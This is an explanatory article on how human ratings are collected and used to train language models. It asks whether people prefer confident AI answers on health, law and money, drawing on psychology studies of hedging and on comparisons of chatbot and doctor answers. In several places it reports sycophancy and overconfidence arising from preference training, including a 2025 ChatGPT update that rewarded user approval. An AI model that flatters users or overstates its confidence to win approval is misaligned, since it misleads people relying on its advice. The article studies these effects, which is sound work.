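# Do people prefer confident, complete-sounding AI answers on health, law and money, and does training on that preference make models overconfident?

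## How ratings of AI answers are collected and used in training

Developers train large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first on large amounts of text and then on people's ratings of their answers. The ratings come from paid workers who compare answers or from the reactions of ordinary users, and developers adjust the model to produce more of what people liked. Researchers also use such ratings to judge how well chatbots answer questions about health, law and money. Both uses treat ratings as a measure of quality, although people can like an answer that is wrong. A particular worry is that people prefer answers that sound confident and complete, and that a model trained on their choices ends up sounding more confident than its accuracy justifies.

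In a made-up example, somebody with a five-day-old cold asks a chatbot whether green mucus means they need antibiotics. Answer A is several paragraphs long. It opens with "Yes, green mucus is a clear sign of a bacterial infection", explains how antibiotics work, urges the person to start a course within two days, adds advice on rest and diet, and wishes them a quick recovery. Answer B is two sentences long: "Probably not, since green mucus is common in ordinary viral colds. It may be worth seeing a doctor if you are no better after ten days, or if you get worse after starting to improve." B has better medical support, because mucus colour alone does not distinguish bacterial infections from viral ones, and antibiotics do not work against viruses.

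Suppose a rater picks A. This shows that one person preferred A to B on one occasion, but not why, because the two answers differ in nearly every way. A is longer, warmer and more confident, covers more ground, gives the person something to do at once, and reaches the opposite verdict. The rater may have no medical training and may simply have believed A, in which case they were honestly trying to pick the accurate answer. The same choice from a thousand raters would be much stronger evidence that people prefer A, but it still wouldn't show why, since they would all have compared the same two answers. A choice of B would also be hard to interpret, because it might come from a nurse who knew the medicine or from someone who dislikes long answers.

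### Kinds of rating

The simplest rating is a score for a single answer. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the OpenAI paper that introduced InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked contractors to score each answer's overall quality from 1 to 7 and to judge, yes or no, whether it had particular faults, including invented facts and harmful advice. Unlike a choice between two answers, scores can show that both are poor. But raters may use the scale differently, so one person's 5 may be another's 3. The separate fault judgments help explain why a rater liked an answer. If a rater gave an answer a 6 overall but marked it as containing harmful advice, the rater evidently saw the danger and liked the answer anyway.

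In a pairwise comparison, a rater reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one, so raters don't have to agree on what a score of 5 means. The share of comparisons that one source of answers wins is its win rate. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a five-point scale, which runs from a strong preference for one answer through a tie to a strong preference for the other, and an eight-point scale that doesn't allow ties. Developers usually reduce these ratings to a simple choice before training, so a slight preference counts as much as a strong one. Lambert also points out that all the answers being compared may be wrong. *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture that accompanies the book, compares the one-word answer "Paris" with a version that adds how long the city has been the capital and mentions the Eiffel Tower. The hypothetical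 rater prefers the fuller version, though both name the right city.

Many chatbots also let users mark an answer with a thumbs up, a thumbs down or another symbol. This feedback costs little to collect and comes from people with real questions, but few of them leave any. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the heart reactions in Meta's chatbot, which users added to about 0.1% of its messages. Hearts were most common in friendly chat, recommendations and personal writing, and users often left one to end a conversation warmly. Han and colleagues labelled every message in their training data by whether it had a heart. A sound answer about a tax deadline would therefore get the same label as a bad answer if the user read it and left without adding a heart.

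### Who does the rating

Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia, and selected them with a screening test. The contractors judged answers to other people's questions, so they had to guess what the asker wanted. Two contractors agreed on the better answer about 73% of the time. Most comparisons had only one rater because of cost. Developers still use paid raters. For example, Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 lists "preference selection" among the jobs the company gives to crowd workers.

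Paid raters follow instructions, which can push their ratings toward or away from confident answers. Ouyang and colleagues told their contractors to put helpfulness first when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. They also told them to reward epistemic humility, meaning openness about the limits of what anyone knows. Their model, InstructGPT, sometimes hedged on simple questions, and they suspected that this instruction was partly responsible. So the method doesn't guarantee that ratings will favour confident answers, and much depends on what raters think their job is.

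Users who rate answers to their own questions have an advantage over contractors because they know what they wanted. But in the antibiotics case, the user cannot easily check the claim about mucus and will probably rate the answer before finding out whether the advice helped. Lambert mentions an open question about whether people should rate answers to questions they wrote, given the risk of sycophancy (rewarding agreement and flattery at the expense of truth). A doctor rating as an expert could spot A's error immediately. But a doctor's choice is poor evidence of what patients like, so measuring the public's preferences requires lay raters, even though they will miss mistakes.

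### Confidence, calibration and overconfidence

Expressed confidence is how sure an answer sounds, regardless of its accuracy. A hedge is wording that weakens a claim, such as "probably" and "may" in answer B. A booster is wording that strengthens a claim, such as "clear" in answer A's "clear sign". A plain statement with neither, such as "Antibiotics do nothing against a virus", can still sound quite sure.

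Overconfidence means expressed confidence that exceeds accuracy, and a single wrong answer cannot establish it as a habit. Somebody who is 90% sure of each of ten claims should expect to get one of them wrong. The proper test is calibration, the match between stated confidence and accuracy over many claims, so that claims made with 70% confidence turn out right 70% of the time. Suppose a chatbot answers ten questions and attaches a percentage to each answer:

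| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 3 | 60% | 30 points |
| 60% | 5 | 3 | 60% | 0 points |
| 75% on average | 10 | 6 | 60% | 15 points |

Overall, the chatbot is overconfident by 15 percentage points, all because of the answers it gave with 90% confidence. Those answers were no more accurate than the others, so users would have gained nothing by trusting them more.

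The overall figure can hide overconfidence. If all five of the 60% answers had been right, accuracy across the ten would be 80% against an average confidence of 75%, so the chatbot would look slightly underconfident even though its 90% claims were still 30 points too high. Researchers therefore often calculate the gap within each band of confidence and average the sizes of the gaps, which gives 15 points for the table and 35 for the altered case. That average doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, so anyone looking for overconfidence also has to track the direction of each gap. Ten answers are also far too few to judge the chatbot, since with five in a band, one more correct answer raises that band's accuracy by 20 points.

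Most chatbot answers do not state their confidence as a percentage. To measure calibration, researchers must assign numbers to phrases such as "probably" or "a clear sign", and the measured gap between confidence and accuracy depends on the numbers they choose.

### From ratings to a trained model

Preference training means training a model to give answers that people prefer. Its classic form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In an early application to language models, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), people picked the best of four texts. Ouyang and colleagues later applied the method to a broad range of everyday requests.

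To build InstructGPT, OpenAI began with GPT-3, a model that had learned to continue text, and trained it to imitate answers written by contractors. For each of about 33,000 prompts, a contractor then ranked four to nine answers from best to worst. A ranking of four answers yields six pairs and a ranking of nine yields 36, with one answer preferred in each pair.

Next they fitted a reward model to the pairs. This is a second language model, altered so that it takes in a question with an answer and puts out a single number, the reward. The link between rewards and choices is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for scoring paired comparisons:

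P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the rewards of the two answers. If the rewards are equal, a rater has a 50% chance of preferring either answer. If A's reward is 2 and B's is 1, the chance that a rater prefers A is 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or about 73%, and a difference of 2 would raise it to 88%. The chance depends only on the difference, so adding 10 to both rewards doesn't change it. Fitting adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible under this formula. If 73 of 100 raters chose A over B, the best-fitting rewards would put A about 1 point above B.

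The formula doesn't include why a rater chose an answer or whether the answer was true. Since most pairs have a single rater, the reward model has to learn patterns that hold across thousands of pairs. If confident answers tend to win, giving them a higher reward will improve the model's predictions, and the same applies to longer or friendlier answers. Lambert points out in a lecture that a single number ends up reflecting helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length, along with the raters' culture and the interface they used.

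In the last step the language model writes answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty holds the model near its starting point. What the procedure maximises, on average over answers, is

reward − β × log(p_new / p_start)

where p_start is the probability that the starting model gave to the answer, p_new is the probability under the model in training, and β sets the strength of the penalty. With β at 0.1, an answer that has become eight times as likely as before loses about 0.2 from its reward. The penalty is there because the reward model is reliable only for answers similar to those it learned from, and a model that wandered far enough could find odd texts with high scores and little merit. It does nothing to check facts. It anchors the model to its earlier habits, whether or not those were well calibrated,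 and a weak penalty leaves room for training to amplify a modest preference among raters.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO) in *Direct Preference Optimization*. DPO trains the language model directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning, so that each chosen answer becomes more probable relative to the rejected one. It keeps the Bradley-Terry formula but replaces the reward with β × log(p_new / p_start).

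Commercial training combines ratings with other signals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes rewards for answers that are correct, helpful, safe and liked by users. An April 2025 update to the ChatGPT model GPT-4o added a reward based on users' thumbs up and down. Han and colleagues gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, and varied the weight on predicted hearts from 0 to 0.3. When a program can check an answer, such as a sum or a piece of code, developers don't need a learned reward. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this stage of training, recommends checkable rewards wherever the task allows them, but says that open-ended helpfulness mostly can't be checked this way. The same is true of much health, legal and financial advice.

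A developer can also train on preferences without collecting ratings. In the last stage of *Rufus-Air* (2026), an openly documented training recipe, a publicly available reward model scores the language model's answers to 75,815 prompts, with a penalty for length. Other teams use AI models as raters. Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown, so it is hard for an outsider to trace any one habit of a commercial chatbot back to human raters.

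### Three claims that need different evidence

The worry about confident AI answers combines three claims: people choose them more often, they do so because the answers sound confident, and training on those choices makes models overconfident.

To show that people prefer confident, complete-sounding AI answers, a study needs many questions as well as many raters, because a hundred people's ratings of one pair of answers are little guide to their preferences on other questions. It should also be blinded, meaning that raters aren't told who or what wrote each answer. If raters prefer an AI answer to a hurried reply, that is weak evidence that they would prefer it to a careful one. Studies also report results on different measures, which readers have to convert to a common scale before comparing the sizes of the effects.

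Showing that raters prefer an answer because it sounds confident requires an experiment that varies the wording. The researcher writes a hedged and a confident version of the same answer, with the same content, length and layout, and randomly assigns raters to them. The test should include both correct and incorrect answers, because a preference for confidence does the most harm when the answer is wrong. Even this design can't fully separate tone from content, because hedging slightly changes the claim. "Green mucus may be a sign of bacteria" is a weaker claim than "green mucus is a sign of bacteria", and a rater who knows that a claim is true has a fair reason to rate the hedged version lower.

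Testing whether preference training makes models overconfident requires measuring a model's confidence and accuracy on the same questions before and after that training. If both rise by ten points, the model sounds more confident, but the gap between its confidence and accuracy stays the same. A wider gap could still come from something else that changed in training, so a stronger design trains two copies of one model on ratings that differ only in how they treat confident wording. Even if raters strongly favour confident answers, the trained model might not become overconfident, for example because checks for correctness outweighed the ratings. Ratings based only on length could also make a model overconfident if the longer answers in the training pairs usually sounded more confident.

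## Which expressions of uncertainty lower people's opinion of an adviser

To test whether people prefer confident answers, a researcher has to pick a hedge for the less confident version. "I'm not sure, but I think you can skip the antibiotics" and "There is about a 90% chance that this will clear up without antibiotics" both leave room for error, but people may react to them differently. Most of the evidence comes from psychologists' experiments on human advisers. Some hedges lower people's trust in an adviser, while others have no effect or even raise it, so two studies of AI answers could reach opposite conclusions just because they used different hedges.

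### The confidence heuristic

People often take confidence as a sign of competence, a shortcut that psychologists call the confidence heuristic. Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, tested it in three experiments with college students. Each student evaluated two fictional financial advisers, who had judged how likely each of several stocks was to rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated and the other was overconfident. According to an early announcement of the work, Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001), both advisers were right about the same number of the 24 stocks. Two thirds of the students still said they would rather hire the overconfident one.

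The students in Price and Stone's experiments thought the overconfident adviser knew more. In the third experiment, they also credited that adviser with more correct predictions, so confidence distorted their view of the adviser's record too.

But both advisers gave probabilities, one higher than the other, so the experiments don't show how either would have done against somebody who said "I'm not sure". It is also unclear how far the result applies to chatbots. Niszczota and Abbas (2023), in *GPT has become financially literate*, warn that people may believe a confidently wrong chatbot for the same reason, but they assumed that the heuristic carries over to AI and did not test this.

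### An unsure adviser and uncertain advice

An adviser can be unsure of an outcome but sure of its odds. For example, a bookmaker who gives a team a 57% chance of winning may be quite sure that 57% is the right figure. Gaertig and Simmons (2018), in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, tested these two kinds of uncertainty separately in 11 studies with 4,806 participants. In most of the main studies, people predicted the results of that day's basketball or baseball games and earned more if they were right. Before predicting, they read advice that was always good because the researchers had based it on betting markets. The researchers varied how sure the adviser sounded and, separately, whether the advice itself allowed for more than one outcome. Participants then rated the advice, including how knowledgeable and trustworthy the adviser seemed.

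The table below uses the researchers' wordings to express an invented piece of advice about a cold. The results are for the matching sports advice, as reported in Chicago Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* (2020) and *Decision-makers don't dislike uncertain advice* (2022), an economist's blog post that quotes the paper at length.

| Wording | Rating compared with a plain statement |
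|---|---|
| "Your cold will be gone within ten days." | (the plain statement) |
| "I am not sure, but I think your cold will be gone within ten days." | Lower |
| "Your cold will probably be gone within ten days." | Lower |
| "I am 90% confident that your cold will be gone within ten days." | About the same |
| "Your cold is more likely than not to be gone within ten days." | No lower |
| "Your cold will last between seven and ten days." | No lower |
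| "There is a 90% chance that your cold will be gone within ten days." | Higher |
| "There is about a 90% chance that your cold will be gone within ten days." | Higher |

An adviser who says "I am not sure" admits to lacking knowledge that a better adviser might have. One who says "There is a 90% chance" is describing the cold, and sounds like an expert. This difference explains most of the table, but "probably" also describes the cold and participants marked it down, while "I am 90% confident" describes the adviser and did no harm. Vagueness doesn't explain why "probably" did worse than "more likely", which is just as vague. The safest reading is that "probably" needs testing separately. In the made-up antibiotics example, answer B opens with "Probably not", so a rater might mark it down for a word that a percentage could have replaced.

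Two further studies asked people to choose between advisers. In one comparison, more than four in five participants preferred an adviser who gave an approximate chance to one who made a flat prediction, regardless of which adviser came first. According to figures quoted in the blog post, 82.4% chose the second adviser when that adviser gave the chance, and 16.2% did when that adviser made the flat prediction.

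This finding is compatible with Price and Stone's, although it looks like the reverse, because people may accept a percentage and still prefer a high one to a low one. In their seventh study, Gaertig and Simmons found that the preference for uncertain advice over certain advice was stronger when the stated probability was larger. They conclude that advisers have no realistic incentive to be overconfident, but their results support only the narrower claim that advisers gain nothing by claiming certainty. An adviser or a chatbot could still gain approval by stating 90% when an honest estimate would be 70%.

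A later paper by the same researchers, *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2023), tested whether people act on uncertain advice. In its 12 studies, 17,615 participants mostly predicted sports scores and then saw a forecast from a statistical model or, in two studies, a human adviser. Some saw only a best guess, such as a total of 45 points. Others also saw a range, such as a 75% chance that the total would fall between 30 and 60. In all but one study, people were at least somewhat more likely to follow advice that came with a range, though not every difference was statistically significant. One possible reason, the researchers suggest, is that a range shows people when their own guess is unreasonable. If so, a range would matter less to a rater who reads a legal answer and has no guess of their own. People can also follow advice without liking it, and preference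 training is based on what they like.

### Why a medical or legal hedge may do worse

Sports fans know that nobody can be certain who will win, so they can see that a flat prediction claims too much. Many health and legal questions, however, already have an answer. Antibiotics don't work on viruses, for example, and hedging on that point suggests that the adviser hasn't learned the medicine. Other questions, such as how long a cold will last or what a judge will award, are closer to predicting a match because the outcome is uncertain.

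In *How to admit uncertainty and still be trusted*, Løhre and Teigen (2020) asked 259 people to read about leaders who had to choose between two options, such as two innovation projects. Some leaders said "I am quite uncertain which option has the greater promise", and others said "It is quite uncertain". Participants rated the leaders who said "it is" as much more competent, by nearly one standard deviation. Leaders who expressed certainty were still rated higher on average, so describing the situation as uncertain hurts a leader's standing less than admitting personal uncertainty, but may still hurt it.

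A second experiment, with 221 people, suggests that effect may be smaller. Among leaders who made the choice, the advantage of "it is" was less than a third as large and could have been chance. Participants also rated leaders who postponed the choice to gather more information as more competent than those who chose, whichever wording they used. In a health answer, the equivalent would be to say what test or symptom would settle the matter.

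Raters also differ in how they judge confidence. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, gave people the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions invite an obvious but wrong answer. Low scorers took high confidence as a sign of expertise, while high scorers tended to take it as a sign of incompetence unless the situation allowed certainty. An average over both groups could show no preference even though nearly everyone had one. Palmeira and Heath also found that advisers seemed more expert if their confidence varied from one prediction to the next. A rater who sees a single answer can't notice this, so the usual pairwise comparison doesn't reward a chatbot for being sure of some things and unsure of others.

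### When a confident adviser turns out to be wrong

Confidence can lower credibility once people learn of a mistake. *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007) showed this with college students who judged witnesses. According to The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, the students at first found a confident witness to a car accident more credible than an unconfident one. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, the students found the unconfident witness more credible. In later experiments, MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney found that neither confidence nor accuracy alone explained whom people believed. They argue that people trust confidence when they have no other information, and switch to calibration when they can see it.

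Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, tested whether the effect of an adviser's confidence depends on feedback about the adviser's accuracy. Participants, mostly students, guessed people's weights from photographs with help from a fictional adviser. The adviser was either about 95% or about 30% confident, and was either right or wrong on five photographs in a row. When participants learned the true weight after each guess, confidence raised the credibility of accurate advisers from 3.67 to 4.00 on a five-point scale and lowered that of inaccurate ones from 2.84 to 2.23. In a second study, a group that got no feedback could not tell accurate advisers from inaccurate ones, and rated confident advisers more credible than unconfident ones (3.54 against 3.20). On average, this group moved 93% of the way towards a confident adviser's estimate and 60% of the way towards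 an unconfident adviser's.

A third group could give up a lottery ticket to learn whether their adviser was right about the next photograph. Of those with an unconfident adviser, 53% did so at least once, compared with 35% of those with a confident one. So confidence made people less likely to check, which is a particular problem when the adviser is wrong.

People who rate professional advice are usually like the group without feedback. A paid rater moves on to the next pair of answers without learning what happened to the person who asked. A user who does find out may still learn the wrong lesson. Most colds clear up without treatment, so somebody who takes answer A's advice will probably get better and credit the antibiotics. A client who settles a lawsuit never sees the verdict they would have got. Even repeated experience may not teach people to judge advisers accurately. In three experiments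 described by the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, people predicted the price of a fictitious stock with help from advisers of varying accuracy, and they still overestimated the advisers after meeting each one several times.

### How patients react to a doctor's doubts

Studies of patients come closer to the questions people put to chatbots, though they do less to isolate the effect of each wording. *Does physician uncertainty affect patient satisfaction?* (Johnson, Levenkron and Suchman, 1988) compared patients' reactions to five versions of a consultation. Patients were most satisfied with the two in which the doctor disclosed no uncertainty. They were least satisfied when the doctor voiced uncertainty and then ignored it, or looked in a textbook. A doctor who checked a computer in front of the patient before prescribing fell in between. Across the versions, patients who thought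 the doctor less certain were also less satisfied (correlation −0.47). A chatbot that adds "I could be wrong" to otherwise unchanged advice is also voicing uncertainty and then ignoring it.

Doctors may lose more of their patients' confidence by voicing uncertainty than by showing it in their behaviour. In a comparison of general practitioners' and patients' views, the two groups agreed about behaviour that shows uncertainty, some of which might raise patients' confidence. But patients rated spoken expressions of uncertainty as more damaging than the doctors expected. The patients who reacted worst tended to have known their doctor for less time, and people who rate anonymous answers have no history with the source.

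Evidence from real consultations is less discouraging. In *Physician expressions of uncertainty during patient encounters*, Gordon and colleagues (2000) analysed recordings of 216 patients' visits to 43 doctors at a university clinic. The doctors voiced uncertainty in 71% of visits, and patients were more satisfied when they did. The link did not hold independently of other features of the visit, so it is not evidence that hedging pleases patients, but it does show that a doctor can admit doubt in a conversation that patients like. An experiment that changes one sentence in a written answer leaves out that conversation, so it may overstate how much hedging lowers people's opinion of an adviser in practice.

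Patients may not hear a hedge as doubt. Pighin and Bonnefon (2011) discuss people who took "possible" as a tactful way to deliver bad news and thought the bad outcome was very likely. If a chatbot writes that a lump is "possibly" cancer, some readers will take the word as kindness, and their rating of the answer will be weak evidence of how they feel about uncertainty.

### Choosing which hedges to test

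A study of AI answers should therefore compare each of several hedges with the same plain statement. It should include "I'm not sure, but" and "probably", which lowered participants' ratings in the sports studies, and an approximate percentage, which participants liked. A version that attributes the doubt to the evidence, such as "mucus colour doesn't show whether an infection is bacterial", would test whether Løhre and Teigen's result applies to medicine. The study should also vary the percentage, since people may welcome an honest estimate of 90% but dislike one of 60%.

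A study comparing expressions of uncertainty needs wordings that convey similar odds, because a hedge also changes the claim. Otherwise, people might rate an adviser who says "I'm not sure, but I think so" below one who says "a 90% chance" just because they take the first phrase to mean 60%. Before the main study, researchers can ask a separate group to put a number on each phrase, then use the matching percentage in the comparison. This would also show whether people read a word like "possibly" as doubt or as tact.

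Pooling all hedges into one "uncertain" condition can hide what raters prefer. Suppose a plain answer wins 65% of comparisons against one that says "I'm not sure", but only 35% against one that states its uncertainty as a percentage. If the study contains equal numbers of each, the plain answer wins 50% overall, and confidence appears to make no difference. If three quarters of the hedged answers say "I'm not sure", the plain answer wins 57.5%, and the researchers may report that people dislike uncertainty. A developer who believed that report might train a chatbot to stop giving percentages too, although raters in this example preferred answers that included them.

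## Reading the comparisons of AI and doctors' answers to health questions

Much of the evidence that people prefer AI answers on health comes from studies that compare a chatbot's answers with doctors' answers. People usually prefer the chatbot's, but whether that is because its answers were good or the doctors' were poor depends a lot on where the researchers found the doctors' answers.

### A chatbot against Reddit volunteers

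Many later studies build on *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions* (Ayers, Poliak and colleagues, 2023). The researchers took 195 questions posted in October 2022 on AskDocs, a Reddit forum where volunteers answer medical questions. Each question had a reply from a doctor whose credentials the moderators had verified. The researchers put the same questions to ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, and removed phrases such as "I'm an artificial intelligence" from its answers. For each question, three health professionals read both answers in random order, picked the better one and scored both. They picked the chatbot's answer in 78.6% of the 585 evaluations.

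| | Doctors | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 52 words | 211 words |
| Average quality, from 1 to 5 | 3.26 | 4.13 |
| Good or very good quality | 22.1% | 78.5% |
| Less than acceptable quality | 27.2% | 2.6% |
| Average empathy, from 1 to 5 | 2.15 | 3.65 |
| Empathetic or very empathetic | 4.6% | 45.1% |

The raters were five of the study's own authors. Nobody told them who had written which answer, but they knew what the study was about, and Ayers and colleagues acknowledge that this could have biased them. They didn't score accuracy separately, but counted it as part of quality.

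Raters didn't always choose the answer they had scored higher for quality. In one published example, someone hit their head on a metal bar while running. The doctor listed warning signs such as vomiting and confusion, and said to rush to an emergency room if any appeared within 24 hours. The chatbot gave a similar list inside a much longer answer. The raters scored the doctor's answer higher for quality (4.67 against 4.33), but all three preferred the chatbot's, which they had scored twice as high for empathy. In another example, someone had a cough that had lasted several weeks. The doctor suggested it might be mild asthma and that an inhaler could be worth trying, while the chatbot recommended fluids, a humidifier and a visit to a health care provider. The chatbot's answer scored slightly higher for quality, but two of the three raters preferred the doctor's.

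The 78.6% is not clear evidence of a preference for confidence, because the doctor was blunter than the chatbot in several of the published examples. The doctor told someone who had splashed bleach in an eye, "Sounds like you will be fine," and added a line on flushing the eye. The chatbot explained at length how to rinse it, listed symptoms that would need urgent care, and said that blindness was unlikely. When someone asked about a lump, the doctor said it wasn't an emergency, while the chatbot said nobody could diagnose it without an examination. All the raters preferred the chatbot's answer in both cases.

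A few examples are weak evidence, but a later study of the same answers supports the same conclusion. In *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, researchers coded the answers and found that the chatbot's had more validation, more praise for seeking help, and more emotional and medical information than the doctors', with less directive language. A large group of online participants also rated the chatbot's answers higher for quality, empathy and trust, although they rated answers as more empathetic when they believed a doctor had written them. These raters seem to have liked thorough, warm answers, and there is little sign that they were responding to confidence.

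### What the length check leaves open

The average chatbot answer was four times as long as the average doctor's, so length could explain much of the preference. Ayers and colleagues checked this by excluding the doctors' shorter replies. The chatbot's win rate fell to 71.4% against replies longer than the median, and to 62.0% against the longest quarter. The researchers stress that the chatbot stayed ahead, but many of the doctors' longest replies were still much shorter than the chatbot's answers. The longest quarter of the doctors' replies started at about 62 words, while three quarters of the chatbot's answers had at least 168. The drop of nearly 17 points from the chatbot's overall win rate suggests that length matters a good deal, although longer replies may also come from doctors who took more trouble.

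The doctors on AskDocs were volunteers writing to strangers whose medical records they couldn't see. A quarter of their replies were 17 words or shorter. AskDocs replies are a fair sample of the free advice that someone without access to a doctor might find online, and a chatbot that gives better answers could be useful to that person. But doctors have more information when they write to their own patients, and in a consultation they can ask questions before answering. The study can't show how ChatGPT would compare with doctors in either setting.

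In *Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Cancer Questions From Social Media* (2024), Chen, Parsa and colleagues tried more directly to equalise length. They took 200 cancer questions from the same forum and told three chatbots to keep their answers to 125 words, the average length of the doctors' replies. Six cancer and palliative care doctors, again co-authors of the study, scored the answers without knowing who had written them.

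| | Doctors | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length | 125 words | 136 words | 140 words | 198 words |
| Medical accuracy, from 1 to 5 | 3.16 | 3.31 | 3.57 | 3.55 |
| Overall quality, from 1 to 5 | 3.00 | 3.25 | 3.52 | 3.56 |
| Overall empathy, from 1 to 5 | 2.43 | 3.17 | 3.28 | 3.62 |

Claude ignored the length limit, so its lead is hard to interpret. GPT-4 roughly kept to it and still scored higher than the doctors on every measure, including accuracy, so length can't fully explain the chatbots' lead, though it may explain much of it. GPT-3.5's lead over the doctors fell from 0.87 points in the Ayers study to 0.25 here for quality, and from 1.50 to 0.74 for empathy. The questions, doctors and raters also changed between the studies, so the drop isn't necessarily due to length. Paired answers could also differ in length even when the averages matched, because the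 doctors' replies varied far more in length than the chatbots' did.

Doctors' answers sometimes beat longer AI answers. *Human vs. artificial intelligence* compared advice on medicines, and the physicians outperformed ChatGPT even though their median answer had 77 words and ChatGPT's had 186. Evaluators at three levels of expertise recognised at least 69 of the 70 chatbot answers as AI. Hiding the source would therefore have made little difference, and a dislike of AI could have contributed to the result.

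### When lay raters judge inaccurate answers

In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues used lay raters instead of health professionals. They collected 150 questions with doctors' answers from HealthTap, an online health service, and generated another answer to each question with GPT-3, an older model than the one in the Ayers study.

Four doctors then judged whether all the information in each AI answer was accurate. A "yes" earned three points, a "maybe" two and a "no" one. "Maybe" meant that the information was debatable or depended on the situation. Answers with at least 10 of the 12 possible points counted as high-accuracy, and the other 44% counted as low-accuracy. An answer with three "maybe" ratings and one "yes" would score nine points and count as low-accuracy, even though no doctor had called it wrong.

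The researchers ran three experiments with about 100 people in each. In the second, each participant rated ten answers, one at a time and without knowing the source, while imagining that they had asked the question. The answers came from a pool of 90, with 30 from doctors, 30 from AI with high accuracy and 30 from AI with low accuracy.

| | Doctors | High-accuracy AI | Low-accuracy AI |
|---|---|---|---|
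| Average length | 47 words | 44 words | 40 words |
| Participants called it valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthy, from 1 to 5 | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Complete and satisfactory, from 1 to 5 | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Would follow the advice, from 1 to 5 | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
| Would seek medical attention, from 1 to 5 | 3.42 | 3.56 | 3.66 |

Participants rated the high-accuracy AI answers as significantly more valid, trustworthy and complete than the doctors' answers. The low-accuracy AI answers also scored slightly higher than the doctors' on average, but those differences could be due to chance. Participants were about equally willing to follow the advice in all three kinds of answer.

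They also did not rate the high-accuracy AI answers significantly above the low-accuracy ones. This is the most worrying result for anyone who trains a model on lay ratings, because the ratings would barely reward accuracy. The result is somewhat uncertain, however, because thirty answers of each kind may be too few to detect a real difference. Each question also had only one AI answer, so the high-accuracy and low-accuracy answers were to different questions.

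Participants may have preferred the AI answers because they were clearer. They rated both kinds of AI answer easier to understand (4.58 and 4.48, against 3.97 for the doctors'), and some of the doctors' replies that Shekar and colleagues print are clipped and full of typing errors. Length can't explain the preference, since the doctors' answers were slightly longer.

The researchers then checked whether knowing the source affects expert raters too. Three of the four original doctors, who knew which answers came from AI, graded the doctors' answers as well. Six other doctors graded both sets without knowing the source. The three who knew the source marked the AI answers significantly lower for accuracy, completeness and "strength", or how definitive an answer's claims were. The other six found no significant difference on any of these measures.

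This matters for the paper's main claim, that people trust low-accuracy AI answers as much as doctors' answers. The graders who labeled accuracy knew they were marking AI, and doctors who didn't know the source might have been more lenient. The researchers also didn't sort the doctors' answers by accuracy, so some of those could have been just as poor. The study better supports the narrower claim that lay raters didn't reliably notice differences in accuracy that doctors saw.

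The strength grades are also evidence against confidence as the explanation, since blinded doctors didn't find the AI answers more definitive. One person asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix air trapped under the skin. The doctor's answer opened with "No" and explained why, while GPT-3 wrote one sentence saying the surgery might help but wasn't guaranteed to. Comparing all AI answers with all doctors' answers can't show whether participants liked the more definitive ones, because each group contained both more and less definitive answers.

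In the third experiment, the researchers randomly labelled the answers as coming from a doctor, an AI or a doctor assisted by AI. The labels had little effect overall, but participants trusted high-accuracy AI answers more when told a doctor had written them (4.55 against 4.10). The same label did not significantly raise their trust in low-accuracy AI answers.

GPT-3 is several generations old, so the share of inaccurate answers doesn't show how often today's chatbots are wrong. Shekar and colleagues argue that their findings about raters will still apply to newer models, which also make mistakes. That seems reasonable, because readers don't gain medical training when models improve, but the study didn't test it.

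### How large the empathy advantage is

Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues (2025), in *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*, reviewed 15 studies from 2023 and 2024 that compared how empathetic chatbots and health professionals seemed when they answered real patients. AI did significantly better in 13 of them, and dermatologists did better in the other two. In the 13 studies whose results the reviewers could combine, including one of the two that dermatologists won, AI led by an average of 0.87 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.54 to 1.20). Standard deviations measure how widely scores spread, and they let researchers combine studies that use different scales. Howcroft and colleagues estimate that the lead is worth about two points on a ten-point scale. A smaller meta-analysis of four studies, *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient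 Communication*, found a similar lead of 1.02 standard deviations for answers written with AI involvement.

The results behind the average range from a lead of 0.99 for dermatologists to a lead of 2.08 for AI in replies to patients' complaints. Howcroft and colleagues attribute 97% of the variation to real differences between the studies rather than chance. The Ayers study had the second-largest lead for AI, at 1.91. Clinicians replied to their own patients, with access to their records, in only two of the 15 studies. AI led by 0.48 in one of these, and dermatologists led in the other. Two studies are too few to be conclusive, but they fit the suspicion that Reddit replies are easy to beat.

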